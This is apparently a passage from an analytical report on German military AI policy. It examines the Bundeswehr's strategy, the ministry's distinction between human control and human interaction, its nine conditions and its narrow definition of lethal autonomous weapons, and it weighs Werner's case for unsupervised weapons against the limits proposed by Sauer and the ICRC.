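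The Bundeswehr's first military strategy makes a similar case. General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's most senior officer, signed it in April 2026. The full text is secret, but the ministry published part of it in *Gesamtkonzeption militärische Verteidigung* (BMVg, 2026). *Gesamtkonzeption* argues that networked sensors already make it hard to escape observation in real time, and expects a force to win information superiority only for a limited time and in a limited area. If this is right, a headquarters has to use what it knows before the advantage disappears. That is a better argument for speed than the army paper's claim that superior information will lead to superior command.

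The strategists consider AI indispensable for managing the huge amounts of data in military decisions, and they make faster information one of six national capability goals. They also observe that automation speeds up operations and "reduces human influence". They conclude that people remain central but that operations must become faster through responsible use of automation and autonomous capabilities. In the published part, they don't explain how people can remain central if automation reduces their influence.

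In the strategy, the ministry writes that the enemy "will" use AI and autonomous unmanned systems without restriction. In the concept, it writes more cautiously that opponents may increasingly give machines the authority to decide and attack. German troops could then face forces that behave in unexpected and partly unpredictable ways, in a faster and deadlier battle. These are planning assumptions, and the ministry cites no case of an opponent acting this way.

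The ministry does not conclude that Germany should hand over the same authority. But it wants to keep reviewing its ethical principles, and to adapt them if necessary, partly so that the Bundeswehr can face an enemy that does not share German values. It also wants to take account of how "normative preferences" change in crises and conflicts. The ministry may simply be acknowledging that people judge risks differently in wartime. But this position could also give a future minister a reason to accept less human involvement once a war has begun, although international law would still apply.

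The ministry also sees not using AI as a risk. Going without it could leave the Bundeswehr inferior to hostile forces and cause hidden long-term costs, and some capabilities might disappear because fewer people are available. The ministry notes that people sometimes make more mistakes than AI systems and react more slowly, but this remark is about manual work in general, not specifically about combat.

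This is a sensible way to assess risk. If a ship's crew rejects an automatic defence because it might hit a civilian aircraft, the assessment should include the sailors who may die if a missile gets through. But the two risks are hard to compare, because the ministry can test how often a program misidentifies aircraft, while the harm from being slower than an enemy depends on a war that has not happened.

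### Freuding's case for speed

Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, who became head of the German army in October 2025, spoke to Reuters after visiting Ukrainian command posts. *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making* (Siebold, 2026) reports his view that conventional methods alone would never be enough to "break the adversary's decision-making ...", an aim that closely resembles Boyd's. He said AI could use the Ukrainians' four years of war data to work out how the enemy had acted in similar situations and recommend countermeasures. He also thought AI could greatly speed up tasks that now took hundreds of people several days.

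Two weeks later Freuding told Euronews that those who see more and process information faster can decide and act faster. "In short: they win," he said (Urbancik 2026, *A 'glass-like' battlefield*). But in the same interview he pointed out that a tank needs a trained crew, working command systems and supplies. He also listed large German gaps in air defence, artillery and electronic warfare, which a faster headquarters would not fill.

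He also called the war in Ukraine "not a blueprint" and suggested to Reuters that the army train its tools on data from German exercises as well. A program trained on Russian attacks from 2024 may give quick and confident advice about tactics that Russian units have since dropped.

Freuding told Siebold that AI would only advise and that soldiers would always be the ones to take "analytical and balanced decisions". He was talking about tools for headquarters, which analyse data and recommend a course of action. He was not promising that a soldier will approve every shot, and the ministry has a different policy on weapons.

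### Control without interaction

The ministry distinguishes human control from human interaction in the concept. Human control covers all the ways people govern a weapon, including its testing, the limits on its mission and the responsibility of the commander who uses it. Human interaction is a person's direct part in selecting or attacking a particular target. The ministry requires control in every case. It wants interaction "whenever possible" but states that not every use of a weapon requires it.

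If a missile flies towards a frigate at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar detects it nine kilometres away, the crew has 30 seconds to respond. The captain may have switched the defences to automatic an hour earlier, for one sector of the sky and for objects above a certain speed, so nobody approves the individual shots. In the ministry's terms, the captain can still have control, because people tested the system, understood it, limited it and chose to turn it on.

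Elsewhere in the concept, the ministry writes that people keep control over critical decisions and that AI is a supporting tool, not an "autonomous decision-maker". This fits the frigate example only if the critical decision is the captain's order to switch to automatic, and choosing between incoming objects counts as carrying out that order.

The ministry does not say how strictly it means "whenever possible", although this largely determines how far German forces may speed up their decisions. On a strict reading, a person must take part unless it is physically impossible, so a crew with 30 seconds would have to approve each shot. On a looser reading, human interaction counts as possible only if it doesn't endanger the mission, so any commander who fears a faster enemy can do without it.

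The ministry does say that the right degree of interaction depends on the situation. It may be lower in air combat or at sea, far from civilians and their infrastructure, than in a city. This is reasonable, and a simple calculation shows why. If *n* civilian objects are in the area, the software mistakes a share *q* of them for targets, and a person checking its choices catches a share *c* of those errors, then

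$$\text{mistaken attacks prevented} = n \times q \times c$$

Suppose the software would wrongly attack one civilian object in a thousand, and the person checking it catches nine errors out of ten. The check would prevent an average of 0.009 mistaken attacks with ten fishing boats in the area and 4.5 with 5,000 cars in a city. It may cause the same delay in both places, even though it achieves very little at sea.

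The deciding factor here is the number of civilians present, and being at sea is only a rough guide to that. Ferries and merchant ships cross the Baltic all day, and airliners fly over it. The ministry says only that less interaction may be enough, which allows for such traffic.

Places that are neither open sea nor city are harder cases. The Bundeswehr is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, where it would have to fight among fields, forests and villages. A forest road there may be empty in the morning and full of refugees by noon. The ministry gives no rule for such places, so commanders would have to decide the necessary degree of interaction themselves, possibly with little time.

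Germany is not alone in moving away from requiring a human act in every attack. At an international conference on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026, Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, said the rule that a person must trigger each weapon was outdated (Ermert 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Outside descriptions of German policy can sound stricter than the policy is. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, Germany explicitly rejects fully autonomous lethal systems "operating outside meaningful human oversight" and regards human control as a requirement that follows from the law of war. Both statements are compatible with the concept, but a reader who doesn't know the ministry's distinction might well take them to mean that a German soldier always approves the target.

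### The nine conditions

To explain what control includes, if not necessarily a human act at the moment of attack, the ministry begins with a promise Germany made in Paris in February 2025. An international AI summit there produced a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and a separate Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems, according to HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*. The ministry treats the declaration as a political commitment that obliges the Bundeswehr to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use of force, within a responsible chain of command.

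Germany and France want all parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons to commit themselves to such standards. The BMVg gives nine conditions that, in the German and French view, ensure human control over weapons with autonomous AI functions:

1. People receive suitable training.
2. They understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it.
3. They can evaluate and monitor its reliability.
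4. They can set and validate the rules for its use.
5. They set precise limits for its mission, including the aim, the types of target, the duration and the area.
6. They make sure, through testing and certification, that it is reliable, safe and predictable, and they protect it from unauthorised access.
7. They carry out the legal review that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.
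8. They take responsibility for the decision to use it and for the limits they set, and also for any violations of the law of war.
9. They use it only within a responsible human chain of command.

None of these conditions sets a minimum time for a human decision. The only time limit is the duration of the mission, which restricts how long the weapon may operate. The conditions also do not require anyone to approve a particular target or to be able to call off an attack after launch. The ministry introduces the nine published conditions with "among other things", so it may impose further conditions in other rules.

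Most of the work of meeting the nine conditions therefore takes place before the battle. In the army's 2019 paper, the fictional Lieutenant Colonel Fuchs lays a barrier of armed drones across the enemy's path. She could meet all nine conditions in the morning and then lose radio contact with the drones in the afternoon. If her order covers armoured vehicles on two kilometres of road for one hour, the conditions work quite well. She has to know beforehand whether the software can tell a tank from a tractor, and she is responsible if she uses it without knowing.

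The ministry's requirements are stricter than the army's idea of a release window, which fixed only an area and a period. The ministry also requires a commander to state the aim and the types of target. But like the army planners, it sets no maximum area or period, so the commander and the legal advisers must judge whether an order covering "military vehicles" in 400 square kilometres for two days is precise enough.

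In a footnote on risk management, the ministry recommends using AI systems in a way that resembles mission command. People give the system a task, look at its first results and then decide how to continue. This suits a drone that searches a forest for six hours, but not the frigate, where people may have only seconds between the first result and the missile's arrival.

The ministry could set different minimum times for judgement in different situations, just as it already accepts different degrees of interaction in different places. Without a minimum, the time for judgement is whatever is left after others have cut the process to save time. For instance, the ministry could require several minutes for any planned attack in a town and none for defence against missiles at sea. A single minimum would be crude. Thirty seconds for each target would leave no time to defend a ship that is 30 seconds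 from being hit, and would be far too short for an attack on an apartment block where a commander might be hiding.

The list also leaves out decision-support software, because it concerns weapons with autonomous functions and this software leaves the attack to a person. An officer who approves a proposal every five seconds interacts with every target, but may judge none of them properly. The ministry addresses this danger in an appendix on the risks of AI, where it warns of excessive trust, of people passing responsibility to the software, and of a harmful habit of accepting its proposals. It also says that software must not steer users with manipulative displays or suggestive wording, and that users must be able to check whether its proposals are plausible.

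These precautions against automation bias are sensible, but they rely on training, and a well-trained officer can still have too many cases to review properly. The ministry sets no limit on how many proposals one person may approve in an hour.

For safety-critical uses, the ministry wants a complete record of how each decision was made. Germany also signed recommendations at the A Coruña conference that call for documented decision-making, so that investigators can establish who is accountable for the use of automated weapons. According to Ermert, only 35 of the 80 states there signed, and the United States and China did not. If the Bundeswehr's records include when a proposal appears and when an officer approves it, the ministry could measure how long officers take to approve proposals.

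Frequent updates may make it harder to meet the conditions about understanding and testing. The ministry wants developers to adapt the software in weapons fairly often, and envisages updates even during a mission. It also requires a new validation after any change, by specialists who did not help to develop the system. For high-risk systems it demands "zero-failure tests", a set of cases in which the software may make no mistakes. In a war, the demands for frequent updates and thorough testing will conflict. If an enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks and validation takes three, each update arrives after the enemy has stopped using the camouflage it was meant to recognise. A commander who accepts an untested update gets it sooner, but no longer knows how the weapon will behave.

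### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The ministry complains that the public often wrongly equates AI in the Bundeswehr with lethal autonomous weapons. The complaint is fair, since most of the uses it describes do not involve machines that choose whom to kill. France's *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239* makes the same distinction and lists decision support, cyber defence, logistics and health among the military uses of AI. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, international debate used to concentrate on autonomous weapons, but policymakers have paid more attention to military AI in general since 2023.

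The ministry's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, however, is very narrow. The ministry agreed the wording with the Foreign Office, and the definition closely resembles the one in the army's 2019 paper. A weapon qualifies only if it is meant primarily for lethal force against people alone. It must also, "without any human influence and control", perceive its surroundings and its own state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it.

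A weapon has to meet all of these requirements. The table below applies them to five invented weapons and compares the results with the broader international definition, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself after activation.

| Weapon | Meant for people alone? | Learns from its attacks? | Lethal autonomous weapon in Germany? | Autonomous in the broader sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
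| Loitering munition, operator picks the tank | No | No | No | No |
| Loitering munition, software picks the tank | No | No | No | Yes |
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drone that hunts soldiers, fixed software | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Drone that hunts soldiers and learns | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no person influences or controls it | Yes |

The two loitering munitions may look identical from outside. Germany is buying such weapons for the brigade in Lithuania, and Urbancik writes that they hover before "identifying and striking a target". It is unclear from this description whether a soldier or the software identifies the target. The answer is decisive under the broader definition but makes no difference under the German one, because the munition is meant for tanks.

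The drone with fixed software is the most troubling case. It searches for soldiers by itself and kills them, which is what many people imagine when they hear the term. But it falls outside the definition, because its developers trained it before delivery and it learns nothing in use. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the label by switching off a weapon's ability to learn in use. Few armies would want that ability anyway, since a weapon that changes its behaviour after every attack is hard to test.

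Even the learning drone may fall outside the definition, because the wording leaves unclear whether "human influence" includes the commander's choice of area and duration. If it does, hardly any usable weapon meets the definition, because hardly any commander would launch one without such limits. If it means only influence during the attack, the drone meets the definition as soon as it flies without a radio link.

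The narrow definition of lethal autonomous weapons makes Germany's rejection of them much weaker than it sounds. The rejection rules out only machines that kill people under nobody's control, which the nine conditions would forbid anyway. The limits on weapons the Bundeswehr might buy therefore come from those conditions. The narrow definition is still defensible, because a government should be able to keep its word when it rejects a class of weapons, and a broad rejection would include the automatic defences that protect ships and camps from missiles.

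### Keeping in practice without AI

The ministry worries that people who use AI constantly or wrongly will lose skills and be unable to take over when it fails. In critical areas it therefore requires them to keep practising without AI, so that the Bundeswehr can cope with enemy interference, for example. Anyone who introduces AI into operations must also plan for a partial or total failure of the software or its networks, develop alternatives and train people to use them.

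This is one of the most useful rules in the concept, because an enemy who can't match the speed of German AI has a strong reason to jam it. But the ministry does not name the critical areas or say how often people must practise, and practice solves only part of the problem. An analysis cell that handles 120 targets an hour with software and five without it would need 24 times as many people to keep the same pace by hand. The ministry wants AI partly because it is short of people, so it is unlikely to have the extra staff when the software fails. The existing staff would have to know how to fight at the slower pace and how to choose which 115 targets to skip each hour.

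For language models in staff and administrative work, the ministry puts quality ahead of speed. It wants people to use them mainly to check and reflect on their own work, not purely as an "efficiency booster". The steps by which a person reached a judgement must always remain visible. An officer following this rule might write her own assessment before asking the software for one. That takes longer than accepting the software's version, but she will notice when the two disagree.

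## The case for letting weapons act without supervision

The ministry prepares for jamming by having people practise without AI, but Werner, the GIDS researcher, would rather have weapons that can carry on without people. In his June 2026 study, he argues that the Bundeswehr should be free to use weapons that find and attack targets without supervision. He would allow this first at sea, in the air and in space, and then on land once machines follow the law of war better than soldiers do.

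Werner is a political scientist and a reserve first lieutenant who once founded an initiative to protect civilians in war. The study gives his own view, not the institute's. He believes all the AI the Bundeswehr now uses is a gradual improvement on older equipment. He thinks a leap in fighting power would also take new ways of fighting and new rules, and that ethical objections are a bigger obstacle to these than technical problems.

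### A strike group behind the front

Werner illustrates his idea with an invented war. Russia attacks Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia and closes the Suwałki gap, the stretch of the Polish-Lithuanian border that connects them by land to the rest of NATO. No substantial American reinforcements have arrived. The Bundeswehr sends a mostly unmanned force into the enemy's rear to tie down troops there, draw units away from the front and perhaps destroy especially valuable targets.

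Reconnaissance aircraft locate the Russian air defences, jammers suppress them, and Eurofighters and unmanned aircraft attack them with missiles. Large vertical take-off drones then fly through the gaps, carrying either several unmanned ground vehicles or a command vehicle for human officers. Uranos KI has worked out the corridors and targets beforehand.

A commander who travels with the force watches it and can intervene. If the commander and the deputies are out of action, someone supervises remotely. If that link also fails, the force can finish its mission alone, within the law of war and inside a "kill box", a three-dimensional area with set boundaries. AI already selects the individual targets and assigns the most suitable weapon to each under remote supervision, so the only change when the link fails is that nobody can stop an attack any more.

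Werner points out that all the sensors and weapons in the story exist or are in development. But that doesn't show that software can command them all together, and he assumes the hardest part, a force that obeys the law of war by itself.

He also wants such a force for economic reasons. An army can take a replacement drone from a depot, while a new tank crew needs at least months of training. Unmanned vehicles need no protected space for a crew, so the same money buys more firepower. These are good reasons to buy unmanned weapons, but they apply just as well to weapons that a person supervises from a safe distance.

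### When the link fails

The argument against relying on supervision is that an enemy can cut a weapon's link to its operators, and a weapon that needs constant contact is then useless. Werner gives the example of the missile ships that the German navy plans to buy. If such a ship is unmanned and loses contact, it has little military value unless it can at least navigate and defend itself.

In *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, a paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. Their recommendations grew out of an October 2025 workshop with 53 German and Estonian participants. They want AI to take over the "decide" and "act" steps of the OODA loop inside a fixed "engagement box", because such weapons would react quickly and be harder to jam. They add that a human decision-maker could still be connected. But this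 safeguard needs a working link, so it would be lost under the jamming that these weapons are meant to withstand.

*More AI for Defence and Resilience*, the English summary of a paper by Beitzinger, Gehringer and Spreen, says that only AI can repel attacks that use AI. If this is right, it supports automatic defences more than weapons that search for targets.

A weapon cut off by jamming can be limited to attacking a target that an operator has already approved, so it need not be either useless or free to find its own targets. Suppose a force launches 100 loitering munitions and jamming cuts off 70 of them, after operators have approved targets for 40 of the 70. The table shows how many can still attack under three settings.

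| What a munition does without its link | Can still attack | Who chose the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off | 30 | People |
| Finishes an attack that a person approved | 70 | People |
| Also searches for new targets | 100 | People for 70, software for 30 |

In this invented case, the force recovers more than half of its losses to jamming without letting software choose any targets. Werner's missile ship doesn't need full freedom either, because it can defend itself without looking for enemy ships. His argument is stronger for a force cut off for a long time. After a few hours behind the front, the strike group will have attacked every target that a person approved, and it must then either stop or choose new ones.

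Another difficulty, which neither Werner nor the Adenauer paper discusses, is that if weapons begin to choose their own targets whenever they lose contact, the enemy decides when supervision ends. A Russian unit could park a jammer beside a village and cut off supervision where it is most needed. A commander can reduce this danger by permitting unsupervised attacks only in areas that staff have already checked, but the check becomes more out of date with every hour that the link is down.

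Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An officer who has lost contact with a weapon cannot call off its attack. That officer may have done nothing wrong at that moment, but whoever launched the weapon knew that jamming was likely and had to take it into account.

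### Torpedoes, ship defences and two kinds of intention

Werner argues that unsupervised attack is less new than it sounds. A modern torpedo can find and attack a ship by itself. The American Aegis system, which controls a warship's weapons, can fire without further human action in some circumstances, mostly in defence. He also cites smart artillery shells and the Brimstone 3 missile, and notes that forces already use kill boxes to coordinate fire support.

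Werner calls these weapons semi-autonomous because a person identified the enemy and decided to attack at the start. Others would label some of them differently. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under the broad definition, Aegis in automatic mode is already autonomous, which would make it a better precedent for Werner's argument than he acknowledges.

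Werner draws his own distinction, based on what the person intended. A submarine commander who hears a frigate, identifies it and fires a torpedo has a specific intention, to hit that ship. An officer who sends a drone to patrol a kill box for six hours has an abstract one, to hit whatever enemy forces turn up there, and may not know whether there are any. Werner asks whether this difference matters for human control but leaves the question open in his technical discussion, noting that some writers see no difference in kind.

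*Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) reports that the American delegation to the UN talks on these weapons argued that the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intention of commanders and operators. An abstract intention, such as destroying enemy trucks, might be enough to meet this standard. But a drone with that order could carry it out perfectly by destroying a truck that its commander would have spared because it was full of prisoners.

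The difference matters most for proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. A commander can estimate the harm and the advantage for a specific target, but with an abstract one has to forecast them for targets that nobody has seen yet. That forecast is easy for an empty stretch of ocean but close to guesswork for a district with several towns.

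The closest existing practice is probably firing artillery into an area to make a hidden enemy move or shoot back. Werner mentions this but considers it less relevant now that reconnaissance has improved. It shows that armies have attacked without a specific target before. But the same rules on civilians apply to artillery, so the practice is not a general justification for attacking this way near a town.

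### From the open sea to a country road

Torpedoes and ship defences work in unusually favourable conditions. A warship sounds different from most other things in the sea, and an incoming missile flies faster than an airliner. These weapons also act soon after a human decides to use them. At 50 knots, a torpedo covers ten kilometres in about six and a half minutes, while Werner's strike group might fight alone for hours. Governments worried about stray weapons long before AI, and a Hague convention of 1907 bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

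These weapons also mainly attack machines. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning at least those autonomous weapons that target people, a ban that would not cover torpedoes or missile defences. According to *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, states have not been enthusiastic about the idea.

On land, the number of civilians can turn good software into a dangerous weapon. If a weapon attacks everything it takes for military, the share of its attacks that hit civilian objects is

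$$\frac{n_c f}{n_c f + n_m h}$$

where $n_c$ and $n_m$ are the numbers of civilian and military objects, $f$ is the share of civilian objects it mistakes for military ones, and $h$ is the share of military objects it recognises. Suppose $f$ is 2 percent and $h$ is 95 percent. In a closed sea area with ten warships and one stray merchant ship, about 0.2 percent of attacks would hit the merchant ship. On roads with ten army trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, 68 percent would hit civilians. The software is equally accurate in both places.

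Werner recognises the problem and would for now allow unsupervised attack only in closed-off areas on or under water, in the air and in space, where he expects to find only combatants in a war. The last stage of his own Baltic scenario, in which ground vehicles fight alone behind the front, would therefore break his rule today. If the fighting took place in occupied Lithuania, the civilians on the roads there would be the people NATO had come to defend.

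His rule is also a little too permissive at sea and in the air. Closing an area doesn't make everything inside it a lawful target. Hospital ships and shipwrecked sailors remain protected, and air-defence crews have mistaken airliners for attackers.

How soon machines could meet Werner's condition for land depends partly on what the law demands, which he believes is mostly recognition. Soldiers surrender and civilians join the fighting through visible acts, so in his view a machine doesn't need to know what anyone is thinking. He takes much of this from Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen who challenges the idea that weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. Heller (2025) answers his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adding that telling a tank from a pickup is the same task for a machine as for a soldier,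 and that soldiers are not very good at it. He accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

Bo (2025) disagrees in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She argues that distinguishing lawful targets and weighing proportionality require judgement about context, not just the ability to classify objects. She notes that many states acknowledge it is still difficult to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting.

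Heller is more convincing about tanks, and Bo is more convincing about proportionality. Werner concedes Bo's point, writing that machines still have fundamental difficulties in applying that rule. An unsupervised weapon in an inhabited area would have to identify targets and judge proportionality correctly, so better image recognition alone won't satisfy Werner's condition. At sea, by contrast, Human Rights Watch's older claim that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards looks too sweeping. Schmitt and Thurnher disputed it in *Out of the Loop* (2013).

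### The moral argument

Some critics would object even to a machine that followed the law perfectly. Heyns (2017) calls such killing "death by algorithm" and stresses that a robot's autonomy is not comparable to that of a human, who can act as a free moral agent. Others say that only people can feel the burden of killing or show mercy, or that killing without running any risk is dishonourable.

Werner answers that the machine carries out an instruction and makes no moral decision. The moral relationship is between the soldier who authorised the attack and the soldiers who may die in it. He thinks the critics compare machines with an ideal human who is rare in war. Most of the casualties in Ukraine come from weapons fired at a distance, and armies have long treated enemy soldiers as data points. Soldiers who fight hand to hand have no time to reflect. Compassion did not protect the civilians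 of Bucha, and a machine does not kill out of anger or fear.

From this, Werner concludes that ethics cannot demand a humanity that modern combat rarely permits, citing the Roman maxim that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. This goes too far, because soldiers can sometimes show mercy. A drone pilot who sees on screen that a man is badly wounded can turn the drone away, and the law obliges the pilot to do so if the man can no longer fight. Werner admits that the central objection, that it is wrong in principle for machines to kill people by themselves, is a matter of belief that argument cannot refute.

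He weighs it against another value, the defence of a free society. He borrows the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency", in which a community whose survival and freedom are in danger may override some of its moral duties. Werner admits that autonomous weapons would be introduced only in the medium or long term, but argues that the Russian threat is also lasting. However, an emergency that lasts for decades is hard to distinguish from ordinary politics and could justify overriding many principles. Werner limits this risk by insisting that the Bundeswehr would still obey the law of war.

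He also argues that because an aggressor's soldiers are themselves in the wrong, sparing them is not a priority, and Germany may use machines that kill every soldier they may lawfully kill. But the law of war gives soldiers the same protection whichever side started the war. More importantly, the argument does not apply to civilians, who have done nothing to lose their protection and are the main reason for keeping a person involved on land.

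### Who is responsible for a mistake

If an unsupervised weapon unlawfully kills civilians, a court may have nobody to convict. Werner replies that the same is true when people are in control. A soldier who makes an unavoidable mistake isn't guilty of a war crime, and neither is an officer who correctly used a tested weapon that then failed in a way nobody had seen before.

Bo accepts that the law already has this gap but denies that it is inevitable. In her view, people too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole system. Errors by programmers, analysts, software and officers combine, and each person can blame someone else. A UN expert group adopted accountability as one of its guiding principles for these weapons. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, argues for a mechanism to assign it. Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues want developers,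 operators and users to be liable for errors, and hope that clear responsibility will prevent paralysis.

Werner proposes to reverse the burden of proof. After a suspected violation, commanders, soldiers, manufacturers and developers would each have to show that they did not know of anything that might have contributed to it. This could help victims who claim compensation, since they have no access to the software or the test results. It would not work at the International Criminal Court, whose statute forbids judges to shift the burden of proof onto a defendant. It could also reward ignorance, because a manufacturer that runs few tests can easily show that it knew of no faults. A duty to look for faults would be better, and the ministry's conditions on testing and understanding a weapon already go some way towards one.

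### How much control is enough

Werner proposes "adaptive human control", in which people approve or supervise attacks only where this makes military sense, and only for as long as it offers a significant advantage. The ministry's "whenever possible" rule, by contrast, requires a reason for leaving a person out. The two approaches may lead to the same result for a frigate under missile attack, but they would differ for a slow attack on land in which a person could take part but the software had a slightly better record.

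He presents his concept as a replacement for "meaningful human control", which he takes to exclude any weapon that attacks without supervision. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published a broader reading, in which human control means all the structures that people create to manage the conduct of war. On this reading, some unsupervised weapons could be acceptable if they followed the rules. Horowitz (2025) also points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, contrary to a common belief, American policy does not require a human in the loop.

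The argument then depends on evidence that machines follow the law better than people. Werner offers two figures, cautioning that they would have to prove accurate. Misidentification caused 50 to 70 percent of civilian losses in Afghanistan, while 90 percent of the targets proposed by Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, were correct. The first figure is a share of civilian losses and the second is a share of proposed targets, so they can't be compared directly. If soldiers carried out 1,000 attacks and killed ten civilians, seven of them through misidentification, then misidentification would account for 70 percent of civilian losses, although the soldiers misidentified at most seven targets. A system that is right 90 percent of the time would get 100 of 1,000 targets wrong.

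Heller asks slightly less than Werner, only that a weapon comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do. But he applies the test to each kind of combat separately and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He expects machines to pass fairly soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in dense cities. Bo doubts that anyone can make the comparison, because we lack statistics on human targeting errors and test results are a poor guide to how a weapon will perform in new circumstances. Heller replies that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that training cannot prepare soldiers for every situation either. He is right that the uncertainty applies to soldiers as well as machines, but under his own rule it counts against the state.

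Even with a clear benchmark, the testing would be laborious. To show with 95 percent confidence that software makes a certain error less often than a share $q$ of the time, testers need a run of about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

independent trials without a single such error. For one error in a thousand, that is 3,000 trials, and they have to resemble the place where the weapon will fight.

Werner doesn't want to wait for such proof before preparing. He expects Russia and China to build unsupervised weapons whatever Germany does, and he sees a global trend towards them. The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), but a command for drone operations can also use supervised weapons. Werner wants the Bundeswehr to write a doctrine for unsupervised weapons now, partly so that manufacturers know there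 will be demand for lawful ones. He would call these weapons "autonomous defence" systems, though the name describes the reason for a war better than it describes a strike group deep in the enemy's rear. Until they are ready, he recommends swarms in which one soldier supervises many machines. He expects decision-support systems to keep needing a soldier's confirmation for the foreseeable future.

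## The case for binding limits

Advocates of legal limits often accept that some weapons have to react faster than people can. Sauer, in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, counts the Patriot air-defence system and the combat systems of German frigates among the autonomous weapons the Bundeswehr already has and should keep using. He considers machine speed indispensable against incoming munitions but doesn't want it to spread without rules to every kind of fighting.

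If that happened, he thinks, nobody might be answerable for civilians killed unlawfully, and a society that left killing to machines would be treating people, including enemy soldiers, as objects. Fighting could also escalate faster than anyone could stop it. He therefore wants Germany to leave life-and-death decisions to people as far as possible, to preserve a chain of legal responsibility for every use of force, and not to speed up all military procedures to machine speed.

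By around 2022, Sauer had given up hope of a quick agreement at the UN. He wanted Germany to adopt binding rules for its own forces first, so that it could argue for them more credibly abroad.

### Three theses on German rules

Sauer's first thesis is that experts already agree that what needs regulating is the division of work between people and machines. He expects that almost any weapon will be able to select and attack targets by itself, at the press of a button, and that the necessary sensors and software may be spread over several vehicles. It therefore makes little sense to write rules for a separate class of "autonomous weapons". He wants a rule that sets out who or what does each task, when and where. He rejects definitions based on criteria such as lethality or the ability to learn, because nobody can apply them in practice. The ministry has since adopted a definition based on such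 criteria.

He overstates the agreement. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats the definition in a recent UN draft as the foundation for all the other provisions. The parties to a treaty need to know which weapons it covers, whereas a ministry can regulate its own weapons one by one.

Sauer's second thesis is that the form of the rules is also clear. Germany would require effective human control over all its weapons and give up any that cannot guarantee it. This control, which is not the same as remote control, requires a person to understand the situation, foresee the weapon's effects and be able to manage them at any time. The effects must always be traceable to a person. Germany would also give up weapons aimed exclusively at people, such as those that search for faces, body heat or a human gait.

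These rules are stricter than the ministry's. A drone that hunts soldiers using fixed software falls outside the ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, but Sauer would forbid it. The requirement to manage effects "at any time" would probably also rule out Werner's strike group as soon as it lost its radio link.

The third thesis is that Germany would lose no military advantage under such rules. Sauer believes that autonomous weapons against people are out of the question for the Bundeswehr anyway, and that it could still use all other autonomous weapons against military targets if people kept control. The form of control would depend on the situation. Like the ministry, he thinks a frigate's crew can be in control without intervening in every shot. But when infantry use a loitering munition in a town, he thinks a person has to select the target and carry out the attack. The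 armed forces would write these differences into each type of unit's procedures.

He adds that soldiers may want such rules to protect themselves, since a munition that selects the wrong target in a town could hit the infantry who launched it. Like Werner, he warns that an enemy could fool image-recognition software, which might make a very expensive weapon cheap to defeat.

### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

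The ICRC wants an international treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recommends two bans, with limits on all other autonomous weapons.

One ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC is especially worried about weapons that keep learning after activation and complex swarms, which may behave in ways that nobody programmed. A platoon of 5,000 drones like the one in the German army's 2019 story might fall under this ban.

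The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to attack people directly. A soldier, unlike a tank, can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. To a sensor, a man laying down his rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states take it as surrender and others as a wish to talk. A swarm that could not recognise such signs might kill everyone it found, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

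This argument depends partly on how well the software works. Sauer and Elvira Rosert, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, therefore argued in a 2019 article that opponents of these weapons should put human dignity first. Better sensors may one day distinguish a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, but the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person would still stand. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, likewise said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology cannot fix the ethical problem.

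The ban also treats soldiers unequally. It would protect an infantryman from autonomous attack but not the crew of a tank, who may find it just as hard to surrender to a drone. The ICRC can cite the treaty on anti-personnel mines as a precedent, since it does not cover anti-vehicle mines. The distinction also has a practical basis, because software is much less likely to confuse a tank with a civilian object than a soldier with a civilian.

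All other autonomous weapons would remain legal within these limits:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. A hotel where troops are staying would not qualify.
- Each operation must have limits on its duration, its area and its number of strikes.
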